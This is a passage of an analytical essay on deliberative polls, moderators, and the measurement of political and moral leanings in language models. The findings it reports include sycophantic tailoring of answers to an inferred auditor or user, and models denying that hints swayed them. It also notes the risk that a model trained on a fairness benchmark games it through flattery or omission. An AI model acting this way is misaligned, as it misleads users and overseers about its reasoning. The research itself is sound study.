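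Climate Assembly UK had a narrower question. In 2020, six House of Commons committees asked its 108 members how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050, a target already in law. The committees did not ask whether the target was right. Four lead experts shaped the programme, with advice from academics and interest groups. Among other things, members recommended that people eat 20% to 40% less meat and dairy. Because the question made emissions the reason for discussing meat, even a balanced panel on farming and emissions would have left little occasion to ask whether chickens matter for their own sake.

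Organisers have begun to use AI to supply missing views. *The Empty Chair (2025)* describes a three-day student assembly in which 19 delegates discussed how their university should meet its climate commitments. The organisers had not drawn the delegates by lot, so the group was skewed, and they used a language model to raise perspectives that none of the delegates held. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions (2025)* reports success with a similar tool, even when people knew that it was an AI. Such tools can correct for a skewed group, but someone still has to decide which missing views to include. A student who thought the commitments were a mistake, for example, would have had a view outside the assembly's question, which was how to meet them.

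### Whether moderators and experts sway the result

Organisers of deliberative polls train moderators to intervene "as little and as neutrally as possible", according to a synopsis from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested what happens when moderators take sides. In 2007, 107 Yale students discussed the writing and exam requirements for their politics course in 24 small groups, and then held binding votes. They did not know they were in an experiment. Some moderators read three neutral statements. Others read three statements in favour of one option, nodded at students who agreed and shook their heads at those who did not.

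Under neutral moderators, 17% of students voted for the less popular writing requirement. Moderators who argued for it raised its share by about 20 percentage points, and arguing for the less popular exam had about as large an effect. The partisan moderators had complained that the script was too restrictive for them to have any influence.

In some groups, Spada and Vreeland also limited students to one minute at a time and let nobody speak twice until everyone had spoken once. The rule mentioned neither option, and students on both sides could accept it. In the first discussion, it raised the vote for the less popular option by about 17 points, but it made no detectable difference in the second. If the first result is real, this neutral rule helped one side by giving the minority more of the conversation than it would otherwise have had.

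Moderators in deliberative polls don't share their opinions, so the 20-point figure does not apply to them directly. One study that Spada and Vreeland review found no robust difference between active and passive moderators who expressed no views. But in a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in what groups decided.

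Herne and Grönlund's *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* reports a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned 671 people to discussions with human moderators in person, human moderators online, or automated moderation online. Opinions moved in the same direction in all three groups, so the moderators' personal influence is unlikely to explain the change. But everyone received briefing materials and could question experts, so the experiment cannot show how much these contributed. Researchers could test the influence of the briefings by randomly assigning participants different versions, each approved by the same people on opposing sides of the issue.

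Of the 231 experts who appeared in the eight Texas polls, 141 appeared only once, yet opinions changed in similar ways across the polls. Among the first three polls, which asked nearly identical questions, no opinion rose significantly in one and fell significantly in another. Luskin and colleagues reasonably conclude from this indirect evidence that a charismatic panellist did not produce the results. But the committees came from the same kinds of organisation, and any blind spot shared by those organisations would have affected all eight polls in the same way.

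### Software as moderator

More than 30,000 people used Stanford's online platform for deliberation between 2018 and 2025, with software doing most of a moderator's work. According to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026), the software normally limits each turn to 45 seconds, prompts people who have been quiet, and never expresses an opinion. Like Stanford's human moderators, it does not correct false statements, though it displays vetted information when the relevant topic comes up. A reflection assistant with the same rule would not correct the woman's belief that chickens feel no pain unless its briefing covered the point.

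People still make most of the choices. An administrator sets the order of the topics, the time for each, and which arguments participants see without clicking for details. The arguments on each side appear in the administrator's order unless the administrator shuffles them. A group can vote to move on from a topic, and the software moves it on anyway after 120% of the allotted time. The last topic ends on schedule.

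AI also tracks which of the vetted arguments a group has discussed least, and sometimes asks a participant what she thinks of one of them. This spreads attention more evenly, but it may also return the group to an argument it skipped because nobody found it convincing. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation? (2026)* cites a study in which participants rated the platform's discussions about as highly as those with human moderators. But *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation (2025)*, a survey experiment, found that people who had not tried such a system were less willing to join a deliberation when AI would do the organisers' work.

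Gelauff and colleagues also see a use for generative AI in drafting agendas for human experts to vet. That would save time, but the experts would start from the sides the model had identified. Many of the employees Madrian and Shea studied kept the default savings rate, and a busy committee might be just as inclined to keep the draft.

When thousands of people submit arguments online, there are too many for a committee to vet or a voter to read. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) write in *Rules Before Oracles* that the power lies in choosing which arguments each voter sees. They propose making that choice with a published rule that relies only on public records, such as who endorsed which argument, so that any voter could check why she saw a particular list and adjust the settings. In computer simulations, the resulting lists covered nearly as many distinct reasons as the best possible lists.

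Publishing the rule lets people check it, but somebody still has to choose between covering as many different reasons as possible and showing the reasons with the most support. If 900 people write that they enjoy meat and ten write about antibiotics, antibiotics would make the list under the first aim but probably not under the second. Syed and colleagues accept that no fact settles this choice and would leave it to the voter.

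Organisers can also use AI to prepare participants before the group meets. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection (2026)*, some participants reflected with an AI before a discussion. Their opinions moved in the same direction overall as those of people in the two other conditions, which the researchers take as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer anyone. But the most extreme opinions within a group moved closer together after AI preparation than after the alternatives, and someone with good reasons for an extreme view might well call that steering.

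### DeliberationBench

If people with opposing views accept deliberative polls as fair, the polls could serve as a standard for judging AI. Hewitt and colleagues tried this with 65 proposals from four American polls, held between 2019 and 2023, on taxes and benefits, voting, climate, and how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans, who gave their opinions on one topic, talked to a chatbot, and gave their opinions again. The chatbot ran on one of six models then in wide use, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Its only instruction was to keep its name and maker secret. A control group, made up of a quarter of the participants, talked to it about travel instead.

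About 44% of those who discussed policy said that the conversation had changed their views. Support for proposals tended to move in the same direction after the AI conversations as it had in the polls. This pattern was statistically significant for both the political and the chatbot questions, and it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects.

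The chatbots did not bring people closer together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 in the polls but stayed about the same after the AI conversations (up 0.03, which could easily be chance). The spread of individual opinions shrank in the polls and grew by about 0.1 after the conversations, though the difference from the travel group could also be chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, but their data do not confirm it. Chatbot users also meet nobody, whereas poll participants spend hours in a room with members of the other party.

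Hewitt and colleagues defend the standard by arguing that people who disagree about where an AI should lead its users can still agree on a legitimate way to change one's mind. In a deliberative poll, people learn facts they lacked, hear from opponents, and change their views mainly for reasons they recognise as their own. This is a serious reply to the third premise (no baseline). It uses the influence that a fair deliberation would have had as the baseline, instead of looking for a conversation with no influence.

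That zero point has values built into it. Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts must choose what goes into a briefing, that nobody can make that choice from a "view from nowhere", and that the ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy. Mill's Calvinist would not accept a weekend of argument as the way to learn his duty. The polls also deal with public policy, so an assistant could not use an informed public's view of a meat tax to decide how far a conversation about Sunday lunch should change one woman's views.

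A correlation between shifts in opinion in the polls and after conversations with an AI is limited evidence that the AI is fair, because it is unaffected by a push that applies equally to every question. Suppose a poll moved opinion on three questions by −1, 0 and +1 points, where positive numbers are shifts to the left, and conversations with an AI moved it by 0, +1 and +2 points. The correlation would be perfect, although the AI moved people one point further left on each question. Comparing the average shifts would reveal this difference, but not a slant that the AI and the briefings share. They could easily share one, since language models learn from the same kind of expert writing that briefing committees use.

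Hewitt and colleagues warn against using the benchmark as a training target. Different methods can produce similar changes of opinion, so a model trained to reproduce the polls' results might learn to do it by flattering people or leaving facts out. It would also score lower for improving on a poll, for instance by telling people something important that the briefing had omitted. They recommend investigating each large divergence from the polls' results, and being especially suspicious of one that benefits the company that made the model.

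## The measured moral and political leanings of language models

DeliberationBench would miss a slant that an AI shares with the briefings. Most researchers look for slant more directly, by asking models questions and recording which answers they favour. A leaning is a measured tendency to favour some moral or political positions over others, and it matters in a reflection assistant because it acts as a default. The woman deciding about meat does not tell the assistant which values to start from, so it starts from those it acquired in training.

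### Questionnaires

Researchers first tested models with questionnaires written for people. They often used the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements place people on a left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale according to how far they agree. In 2023, Hartmann and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers were left-libertarian. That year, Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with those of Americans in Pew surveys, and found that leading models' answers were closer to those of educated liberals than to those of the general public. According to *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), audits frequently find a left-liberal tilt, but the result varies with the topic, the wording and the model.

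Questionnaires are easy to repeat, and researchers can compare the answers with those of real voters. But a score in the centre is hard to interpret. A model that picks at random between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree" (scored −2, −1, 1 and 2) will average close to 0 over 62 statements, so it will look moderate. A model that takes extreme left-wing positions on half the statements and extreme right-wing positions on the other half will also score 0. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) hypothesizes that the smallest models often score near the centre because they barely respond to what the statements mean.

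A left-leaning score is also hard to interpret, as Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* when they varied who was asking. They gave three questionnaires to six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick), and all six leaned left on all three. The largest questionnaire had 1,540 Pew survey questions that Democrats and Republicans had already answered. The models answered more like Democrats on 57% to 63% of these questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 that divided the parties most.

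The researchers then repeated 500 of the most partisan questions, adding one sentence about the person asking.

| What the model learned about the person asking | Questions on which it answered more like Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the share above |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

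Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models adapt their answers to an assumed questioner even when they aren't told who is asking. They asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. When the questioner was not introduced, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time, not far below the 87% for a questioner introduced as a progressive Democrat. When the researchers asked who was probably asking, 94% of the replies described a researcher, a pollster or an academic. On this view, a questionnaire partly measures a model's prediction of what an academic would like to hear.

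Some of this may have other explanations. The sentence for the Republican read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and a model might take that as a request for a conservative view. The sentence for the progressive could move the answers less, since most were already on the Democratic side. Törnberg and Schimmel also acknowledge that a model's report of what somebody wants to hear may not describe what produced its answer. They still accept that the lean to the left is real under the usual test conditions.

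The models often said they imagined an academic because the questions were multiple-choice, so they may not imagine one in an ordinary conversation about Sunday lunch. The woman also gives the assistant many clues about herself. If she mentions her mother's roast in her first message, it may infer that she is more traditional than if she mentions a documentary about slaughterhouses, and it may start from different values as a result.

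### Open-ended questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow part of how people use chatbots. OpenAI instead wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from angry liberal to angry conservative. Another model graded the replies from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's politics, amplifying them, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing to answer without a good reason.

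OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of up to 0.138 and 0.107, respectively, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower. The models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and more on emotional ones. Angry liberal questions biased their answers more than angry conservative ones did. The most common faults were stating opinions, covering one side more, and amplifying the user's feelings.

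This test comes closer to advice than a questionnaire does, because the model writes free-form answers and because covering one side more steers users by selection. But the standard is OpenAI's own. Its staff wrote reference answers to illustrate the company's idea of objectivity and used those answers to develop the grading rules. If the reference answer on farming never mentioned chickens' suffering, a grader relying on those rules might not notice that a model had left it out. The test also excludes web search, which determines much of what users read about a candidate or policy.

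OpenAI also applied its grading to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. Most responses are not about politics, so this figure depends heavily on how many are. If one response in a hundred were political, fewer than 1% of the political ones would show bias, but if one in a thousand were, the share could be close to 10%. The estimate also counts individual responses, so it would miss any influence that many small choices may have on a user over time if no grader would flag them individually.

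### Paired prompts from opposing sides

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as requests for essays defending Republican and Democratic health care policy. A grader then checks whether the replies are equally detailed, engaged and well supported, so the testers don't have to decide on a correct answer. A model that wrote three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would fail. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics.

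Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of the pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 Maverick on 66%. Anthropic regards the top four as roughly equal. It also warns that the models ran under different settings and that a company's general instructions to its model can noticeably change the result.

The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the test. Anthropic checked a sample with GPT-5 as grader, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This makes simple favouritism by Claude unlikely. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as even-handed. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but had not done what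 the user asked.

The test comes close to measuring what Patten calls neutral treatment, since it compares the help each side receives, regardless of which side wins. It works well for users who have already chosen a side. But an assistant could write equally strong essays for and against eating meat and still open every conversation with an undecided user by asking about farms. That assistant would get a perfect score, because an undecided user's request has no opposing request to compare it with.

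Each user also sees only one of the two replies. In a separate measure, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged the other side in 35% of its responses and Opus 4.1 in 46%. Leaving out the other side is reasonable when someone has asked for a persuasive essay, but a high score for even-handedness does not imply that any one person heard both sides.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, noted that the pages it had consulted did not give the number of prompt pairs behind the score or name the grader. The site also ran its own test on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and an outside model judged them even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. This is encouraging but weak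 evidence, because a model that failed on 8% of all possible pairs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 36.

Anthropic has also published some of the character traits it has trained Claude to have, including views about what counts as help. One reads, in part, that it is "not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives", whereas Lara's SocrAI is designed to push them to do so. A trait of this kind favours neither political party, but it favours whatever the user already believes, so it would favour the woman's current habit of eating meat most days.

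### Ratings by each side

Another method is to show the same answers to people from both parties and ask how slanted each one is. Applying Jonathan Stray's proposal that both sides should approve of an AI's answers about equally would require ratings like these. An advantage of this method is that users, rather than the company, decide what counts as slanted.

Raters judge from their own positions, though. If Republicans place an answer two points to the left of fair and Democrats place it exactly at fair, we cannot tell from the ratings which group is right. Raters also cannot object to omissions they know nothing about, and the same is true of participants who rate the briefing for a deliberative poll. Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest a way to pass the test dishonestly. If people rate their own conversations instead of a fixed set of answers, a model could earn equal approval from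 Republicans and Democrats by telling each group what it likes to hear.

### An American ballot and a Swedish election

Independent researchers tested newer models before the 2026 elections, and their results seem to conflict. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a study by Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University. The researchers asked SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT named the Democrat in 97%. Even in heavily Republican districts, GPT chose the Democrat 57 times out of 67.

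These numbers measure the direction of a preference much better than its strength. A model that found Democrats very slightly better in every race would name the Democrat every time, and so would a model that found Republicans intolerable. OpenAI replied that the researchers had used its developer interface and that the results did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Users can also demand a single name, but many would not, and a model asked a less forceful question might list both candidates' positions.

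The searches are more informative about selection. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23%. They also included non-partisan sites. A voter who asked only for facts could receive the same mix of sources without any recommendation.

*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026) reproduces a statement from Chalmers University of Technology about a Swedish test based on ordinary writing tasks. Before the autumn election, Chalmers researchers had six models write about 107 political issues. They collected just over 148,000 analyses, arguments, opinion pieces and posts, and compared the positions in them with those of the parties. The models favoured no single party and usually took positions somewhere in the middle. GPT mostly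 wrote neutral texts, while Grok differed markedly from the others on migration, crime and gender.

So GPT looks strongly partisan when it has to vote on an American ballot and balanced when it writes in Swedish. The versions may have differed, but so did the tasks, and a forced vote reveals a preference that a balanced essay can leave out. The political centre also varies by country. A centrist Swedish view on public health care might put an American well to the left. The centre is not neutral either. If someone holds a view near the edge of Swedish politics, five of the six models usually write from a different position.

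### Moral leanings

A model can treat political parties alike and still have a moral leaning. For example, it might discuss every question in terms of harm and personal choice, and seldom mention duty, loyalty or the sacred. OpenAI drew many of the topics in its test from party platforms, so the test would reveal little about how a model discusses the treatment of chickens or what a daughter owes her mother.

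*MOREBENCH* (2025) measures which considerations models include in their reasoning. It has 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend made to show they care. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning about the dilemmas, with at least 20 criteria for each. An automatic grader used these criteria to check the reasoning that models produce before they answer. GPT-5 met 56% of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations, Claude Opus 4.1 met 53%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro met 32%. All the models did much better on the criteria for avoiding harmful or illegal advice, meeting between 72% and 86% of them.

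A low score means that a model overlooked things an expert would have raised, and a user of that model may never hear of them. The scores may exaggerate this, because the grader read the preliminary reasoning and a final answer can contain more. The scores also depend on the judgement of the experts, more than half of whom were American and nearly three quarters of whom were men. A second expert reviewed each list, and in a sample of 30 dilemmas the lists favoured neither answer, but they could still leave out what matters to people unlike any of the reviewers.

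The same project asked models to reason within a particular moral theory. They met about 66% of the criteria for Kant's ethics of duty and 65% for utilitarianism, but 58% for Aristotle's ethics of character and 57% for contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. These scores measure skill rather than preference, since the models were told which theory to use. But if the woman wanted to think about what kind of daughter she is, she would probably get slightly worse help than someone who wanted to add up the suffering.

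A model's apparent values also depend on which answers a test allows. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that most tests offer only two options. The researchers took 307 dilemmas and added a compromise and an option that changed the terms of the conflict. People and models often preferred the compromise to either original option. In the dilemmas about human relationships, the extra options made seven leading models less likely to choose an answer that expressed freedom, by between 4 and 8 percentage points, compared with a change of less than 1 point among people. A test with only two options would therefore have made these models seem to care more about freedom than they do when they have a wider choice.

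The models also chose the added options 82% of the time when GPT-5 had written them, but 41% of the time when people had. Human judges chose them 62% and 60% of the time, respectively. The two sets of options came from different dilemmas, so the difference might have another cause. But if models do favour ideas phrased the way a model would, the woman's halting suggestion about Sundays would be at a disadvantage beside one the assistant had drafted.

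### Verdicts that change with the set-up

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) also tested whether models keep to their moral verdicts when a question is put differently. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 judged 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers then changed the presentation of each story while keeping the conflict the same.

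Trivial edits, such as a different time of day, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about the same share that changed when the models judged an identical story again. Telling the story from a different point of view changed 24%. In one post, a man wondered whether he had been wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but three of the four blamed him when the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

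The format of the task mattered most. When the models had to choose a verdict from a list, they blamed the narrator alone in 38% of cases. When they received only the story and could reply freely, they did so in 9%, and mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. A second model sorted these free replies into categories. Two people who checked a sample agreed with each other on the exact category only 66% of the time, but on whether the narrator was to blame 89% of the time, so the drop in blame is probably real. A forced verdict is therefore weak evidence of how stern a model will be with someone who comes for help.

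In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro in scripted conversations. A simulated user described a dilemma, gave one reason for acting and one against, and asked what to do. As one would hope, small talk about the weather did not affect the models' advice and relevant new facts did. But reversing the order of the two reasons changed whether a model recommended acting in 13% to 22% of cases. The order made little difference when both reasons came in one message. When they came in separate messages, the later one counted for more.

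In some of these conversations, the user began by saying what they thought they should do. On average, this moved the advice of both Gemini models and GPT towards the user's view by 2% to 6.5% of the scale, and had no detectable effect on Claude's advice. Shifts in individual cases could be much larger. Given these shifts and the effect of order, a user can influence the advice she gets by mentioning her mother last, or by saying at the start that she would rather not change her diet.

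Tennant and colleagues compare a model that reverses its advice in this way to one that gives 4 for 3 + 1 but 5 for 1 + 3. The comparison is too harsh for dilemmas where the reasons on each side are almost equally strong, because a tiny influence can change the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts changed most in ambiguous cases, where a model had already given different answers to the same story. But people rarely ask for help with easy questions, so a reflection assistant will mostly get ambiguous ones.

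A model that shows no preference between two groups can still be easier to sway toward one of them. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five families of models to make forced choices, such as whether to save five young people or six old ones. They added short hints, for example that the user preferred one group, and tried each hint in both directions. Across three sets of questions, the hints moved the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, while repeating the questions moved them by 1 to 2.5 points. In two of the sets, the models had no detectable preference between some groups without a hint, but in about 40% of those cases they still yielded more to a hint for one group than to the same hint for the other.

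Some hints moved a model in the direction opposite to the one they suggested. When Blandfort and colleagues asked the models about these cases afterwards, 78% of the time the model recognised the hint but denied that it had made any difference. So a user cannot rely on the assistant to tell her whether her remarks have influenced its advice.

A measured leaning therefore depends partly on the model and partly on how it is tested. The model does contribute, since the lean to the left appeared in three questionnaires and six models, and trivial changes of wording seldom alter a verdict. But a single score describes a model in one situation, usually with a stranger who reveals nothing about herself and wants an answer from a list. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend measuring how a model responds to a realistic range of people. For a reflection assistant, that would include people who seem to want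 to keep eating meat and people who seem to want to stop.

### From a leaning to a change of mind

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter et al., 2024) reports evidence from the 2024 American presidential campaign that models' leanings affect users. In a simulated election, 18 models preferred the Democratic candidate. Then 935 registered voters each had a short conversation about the election with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, which had no instruction to persuade anyone. The Democratic lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points, a change that needs only about 18 people to switch from the Republican to the Democrat, or 36 undecided people to choose the Democrat. A shift of that size would matter in a close election, but the experiment did not identify which feature of the conversations caused it. Accurate information about the candidates could have moved people too.

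Later experiments without instructions to persuade, including those by Rahman and colleagues and by Wise and colleagues, have had mixed results. Even where people's views shifted, it is unclear whether the assistant's leaning caused the shift, because the experiments did not test whether a model with a stronger leaning moves people further.

A chatbot's even-handedness score may not reliably predict how it influences people's opinions. In DeliberationBench, chatbots from six companies had very similar effects on opinions, although models from five of those companies had scores ranging from 66% to 97% in Anthropic's even-handedness test. The comparison is rough, because the two studies covered different questions and may have tested different versions of the models.

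News reports sometimes suggest that chatbots affect votes without evidence from voters. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) describes an analysis which found that six chatbots handled political questions very differently and that some had clearer partisan slants than others. Such differences are a reason to suspect that chatbots affect votes, but only a study of voters could show it.

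A model's quiz answers and its advice differ more when somebody wants to think through a moral question. Suppose a model, when forced to answer yes or no, always says that eating factory-farmed chicken is wrong. In conversation it might never say so, and instead ask a user whom she eats with, listen to her describe her Sunday meals, and help her settle on one dinner a week without meat. Another model might refuse to take a position in every quiz but begin every conversation by describing crowded barns. A questionnaire would rate the first model as biased and the second as neutral, though the second is the one that steers people away from meat.

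To learn whether an assistant's measured leaning predicts its effect on users, researchers would have to test both in the same assistants. They could measure each assistant's leaning on a question, randomly assign undecided people to the assistants, and record which considerations each assistant raised and in what order. They could then compare people's conclusions with what they had heard. If the conclusions followed the considerations raised and not the measured leanings, the companies' present tests would be measuring the wrong thing for this purpose, and a better test would start with undecided users.

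## Whether neutrality is incoherent or can be approached by degrees

On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and Llama 4 Maverick scored 66%. Anyone who compares these scores assumes that one assistant can be more neutral than another. But if the four-premise argument is right and no assistant is neutral, it is unclear what the higher-scoring one is closer to.

Neutrality could be incoherent, unattainable or approachable. It is incoherent if nothing definite would count as reaching it. For example, no traveller can get closer to the middle of the Earth's surface, because the surface has no middle. Neutrality is unattainable if it is definite but out of reach, and approachable if one can be nearer to it or further from it. Absolute zero is both unattainable and approachable, since physicists cannot cool anything to it but have come within a billionth of a degree.

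Most senses of neutrality are indefinite until somebody specifies more, much as the Earth's surface has no definite middle until somebody names three cities and asks for the point equally far from all of them. Neutral effect is incoherent without a baseline. If the baseline is what the woman deciding about meat would have concluded alone, researchers can estimate how far an assistant departs from it by giving some people the assistant and others nothing. Neutral procedure is definite once somebody lists the views that the rules must not assume. It is attainable if the list is short, but probably not if the list includes the view of Mill's Calvinist. Neutral treatment needs a unit, such as minutes or arguments, before anyone can say whether two sides received the same amount.

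Neutral aim needs no such choice. Designers can simply not intend to favour any side, so the target is definite and attainable.

### The case that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality in AI is impossible in theory and in practice, but that developers should approximate it. Their arguments support different conclusions.

Fisher and colleagues begin with the claim that nobody can avoid taking a position, because even neutrality affirms values such as tolerance and civility. This is true, but a referee who values fair play does not thereby favour either team. The argument does show that one cannot be neutral towards people who reject tolerance. Fisher and colleagues concede that a neutral justification may be possible for those who accept the values behind it. The legal scholar Michael Perry, whom Iwasa quotes, goes further, writing that there is "no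 neutral justification for neutral political justification". However, partisan reasons for being neutral need not make a person's conduct partisan. A company could adopt a neutral procedure purely to please its customers.

They also argue, much as Iwasa does, that the middle ground between left and right is itself a position. This counts against an assistant that recommends compromise, but less against one that describes several positions without recommending any, since describing a view is different from holding it.

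On this argument, doing nothing is not neutral either, because it favours the stronger side. But saying that silence favours one side requires a neutral baseline to compare it with. If there is such a baseline, some other conduct might match it, and if there is none, nobody can say that silence is biased. The argument therefore rules out inaction as neutral relative to one baseline, but leaves open whether some other conduct could be neutral.

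They also doubt that anyone could evaluate neutrality, because intentions are hidden and consequences uncertain. That makes neutrality hard to verify, but not impossible to achieve. Nobody can establish that a coin is perfectly fair, but 10,000 tosses are usually enough to estimate its chance of landing heads to within a percentage point. Researchers can measure an assistant's average effect in the same way, if they agree on the baseline.

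The technical argument is that models learn from biased data and biased human raters, and that their answers vary at random. A model that was neutral on average could still give a biased answer to a particular user, which matters because she has only one conversation. The argument is a reason to think that neutrality is out of reach, but it assumes that neutrality is well defined.

Training can narrow a model's political range. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) uses 84 political prompts to compare a language model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. On a scale derived from the model's internal activity, the earlier version's scores ran from −0.5 to 1.25, while the trained version's fell in a narrow band around 0.17. The earlier version wrote in a partisan voice, left-leaning on some prompts and right-leaning on others, while the trained one acknowledged complexity and listed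 perspectives. The researchers built the scale from the trained version, so they cannot be sure that the earlier scores measure partisanship. They think the partisan structure remains after training. If so, training has brought the answers closer to neutral by some standards without removing the model's internal leanings.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques and judge each by five characteristics: utility (giving useful information), safety (avoiding harm), clarity (being easy to interpret), fairness (treating all viewpoints impartially), and user agency (leaving the user in control). The table lists the characteristics they think each technique lacks.

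| Level | Technique | What happens | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The system declines to answer | Utility, user agency |
| Answer | Avoidance | It says something related without answering | Clarity, user agency |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
| Answer | Output transparency | It gives a biased answer and labels the bias | Safety, fairness |
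| System | Uniform neutrality | It answers alike, whoever asks | User agency |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It matches each user's own bias | Safety, fairness |
| System | System transparency | The developer describes the system's overall bias | Safety, fairness |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among systems with different biases | Safety, clarity |

The trade-offs are mostly familiar from other attempts to be neutral. A refusal may keep members of a minority from learning their rights. An answer that includes every reasonable viewpoint may be too long to read and may make a weak view look as credible as a strong one. Labelling a bias does not remove its influence, since people who knew a model was biased have still changed their political decisions after talking to it. A diversity of systems helps only if they differ, and most current ones lean the same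 way.

Fisher and colleagues use fairness to measure how close a system comes to true neutrality. According to their own table, three of the eight approximations lack it. Labelling a bias, publishing it and matching it to the user may be good policies, but it is hard to see how they make a system more neutral. They are better described as ways of being honest about a bias or giving users a choice of biases.

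Uniform neutrality and reflective neutrality also conflict. An assistant becomes less reflectively neutral if it gives the vegan and the cattle farmer the same answer, and less uniformly neutral if it gives each of them an answer they find congenial. An assistant that opened every conversation by mentioning farms would be perfectly uniform. The eight techniques therefore do not lie on a single scale from less to more neutral.

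Fisher and colleagues suggest a flowchart for choosing an answer's technique to suit the question. They tested models against it, judging for themselves which technique each question called for. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints on 99.3% of political opinion questions, as they wanted. On questions about universal human rights they wanted a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints 68.8% of the time. The flowchart treats some questions, such as whether we should have slavery, as having little or no debate. Most people would agree about slavery, but someone who rejects one of the rights in the United Nations declaration would consider Claude's answers more neutral than direct ones. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) repeats the framework and calls for more evaluations of this kind.

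### Thirty minutes for three positions

From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, many people believe that broadcasters responded by avoiding controversy, and critics of neutrality warn that it can give fringe views as much airtime as popular ones. Even a broadcaster who wanted to comply would have had to decide how much time to give each view.

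Suppose an assistant has 30 minutes to discuss three positions on meat. In the population, 60% think people should eat it as they do now, 30% think they should cut down, and 10% think they should give it up. Equal time gives each position 10 minutes, while time in proportion to support gives them 18, 9 and 3. A panel of philosophers might rate the arguments and decide that the positions deserve 6, 9 and 15 minutes, and another panel might reverse those numbers.

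One way to measure bias is to count the minutes that would have to move from one position to another to satisfy a rule.

| Minutes for eating as now, cutting down, giving up | Distance from equal time | Distance from proportional time | Distance from time by strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
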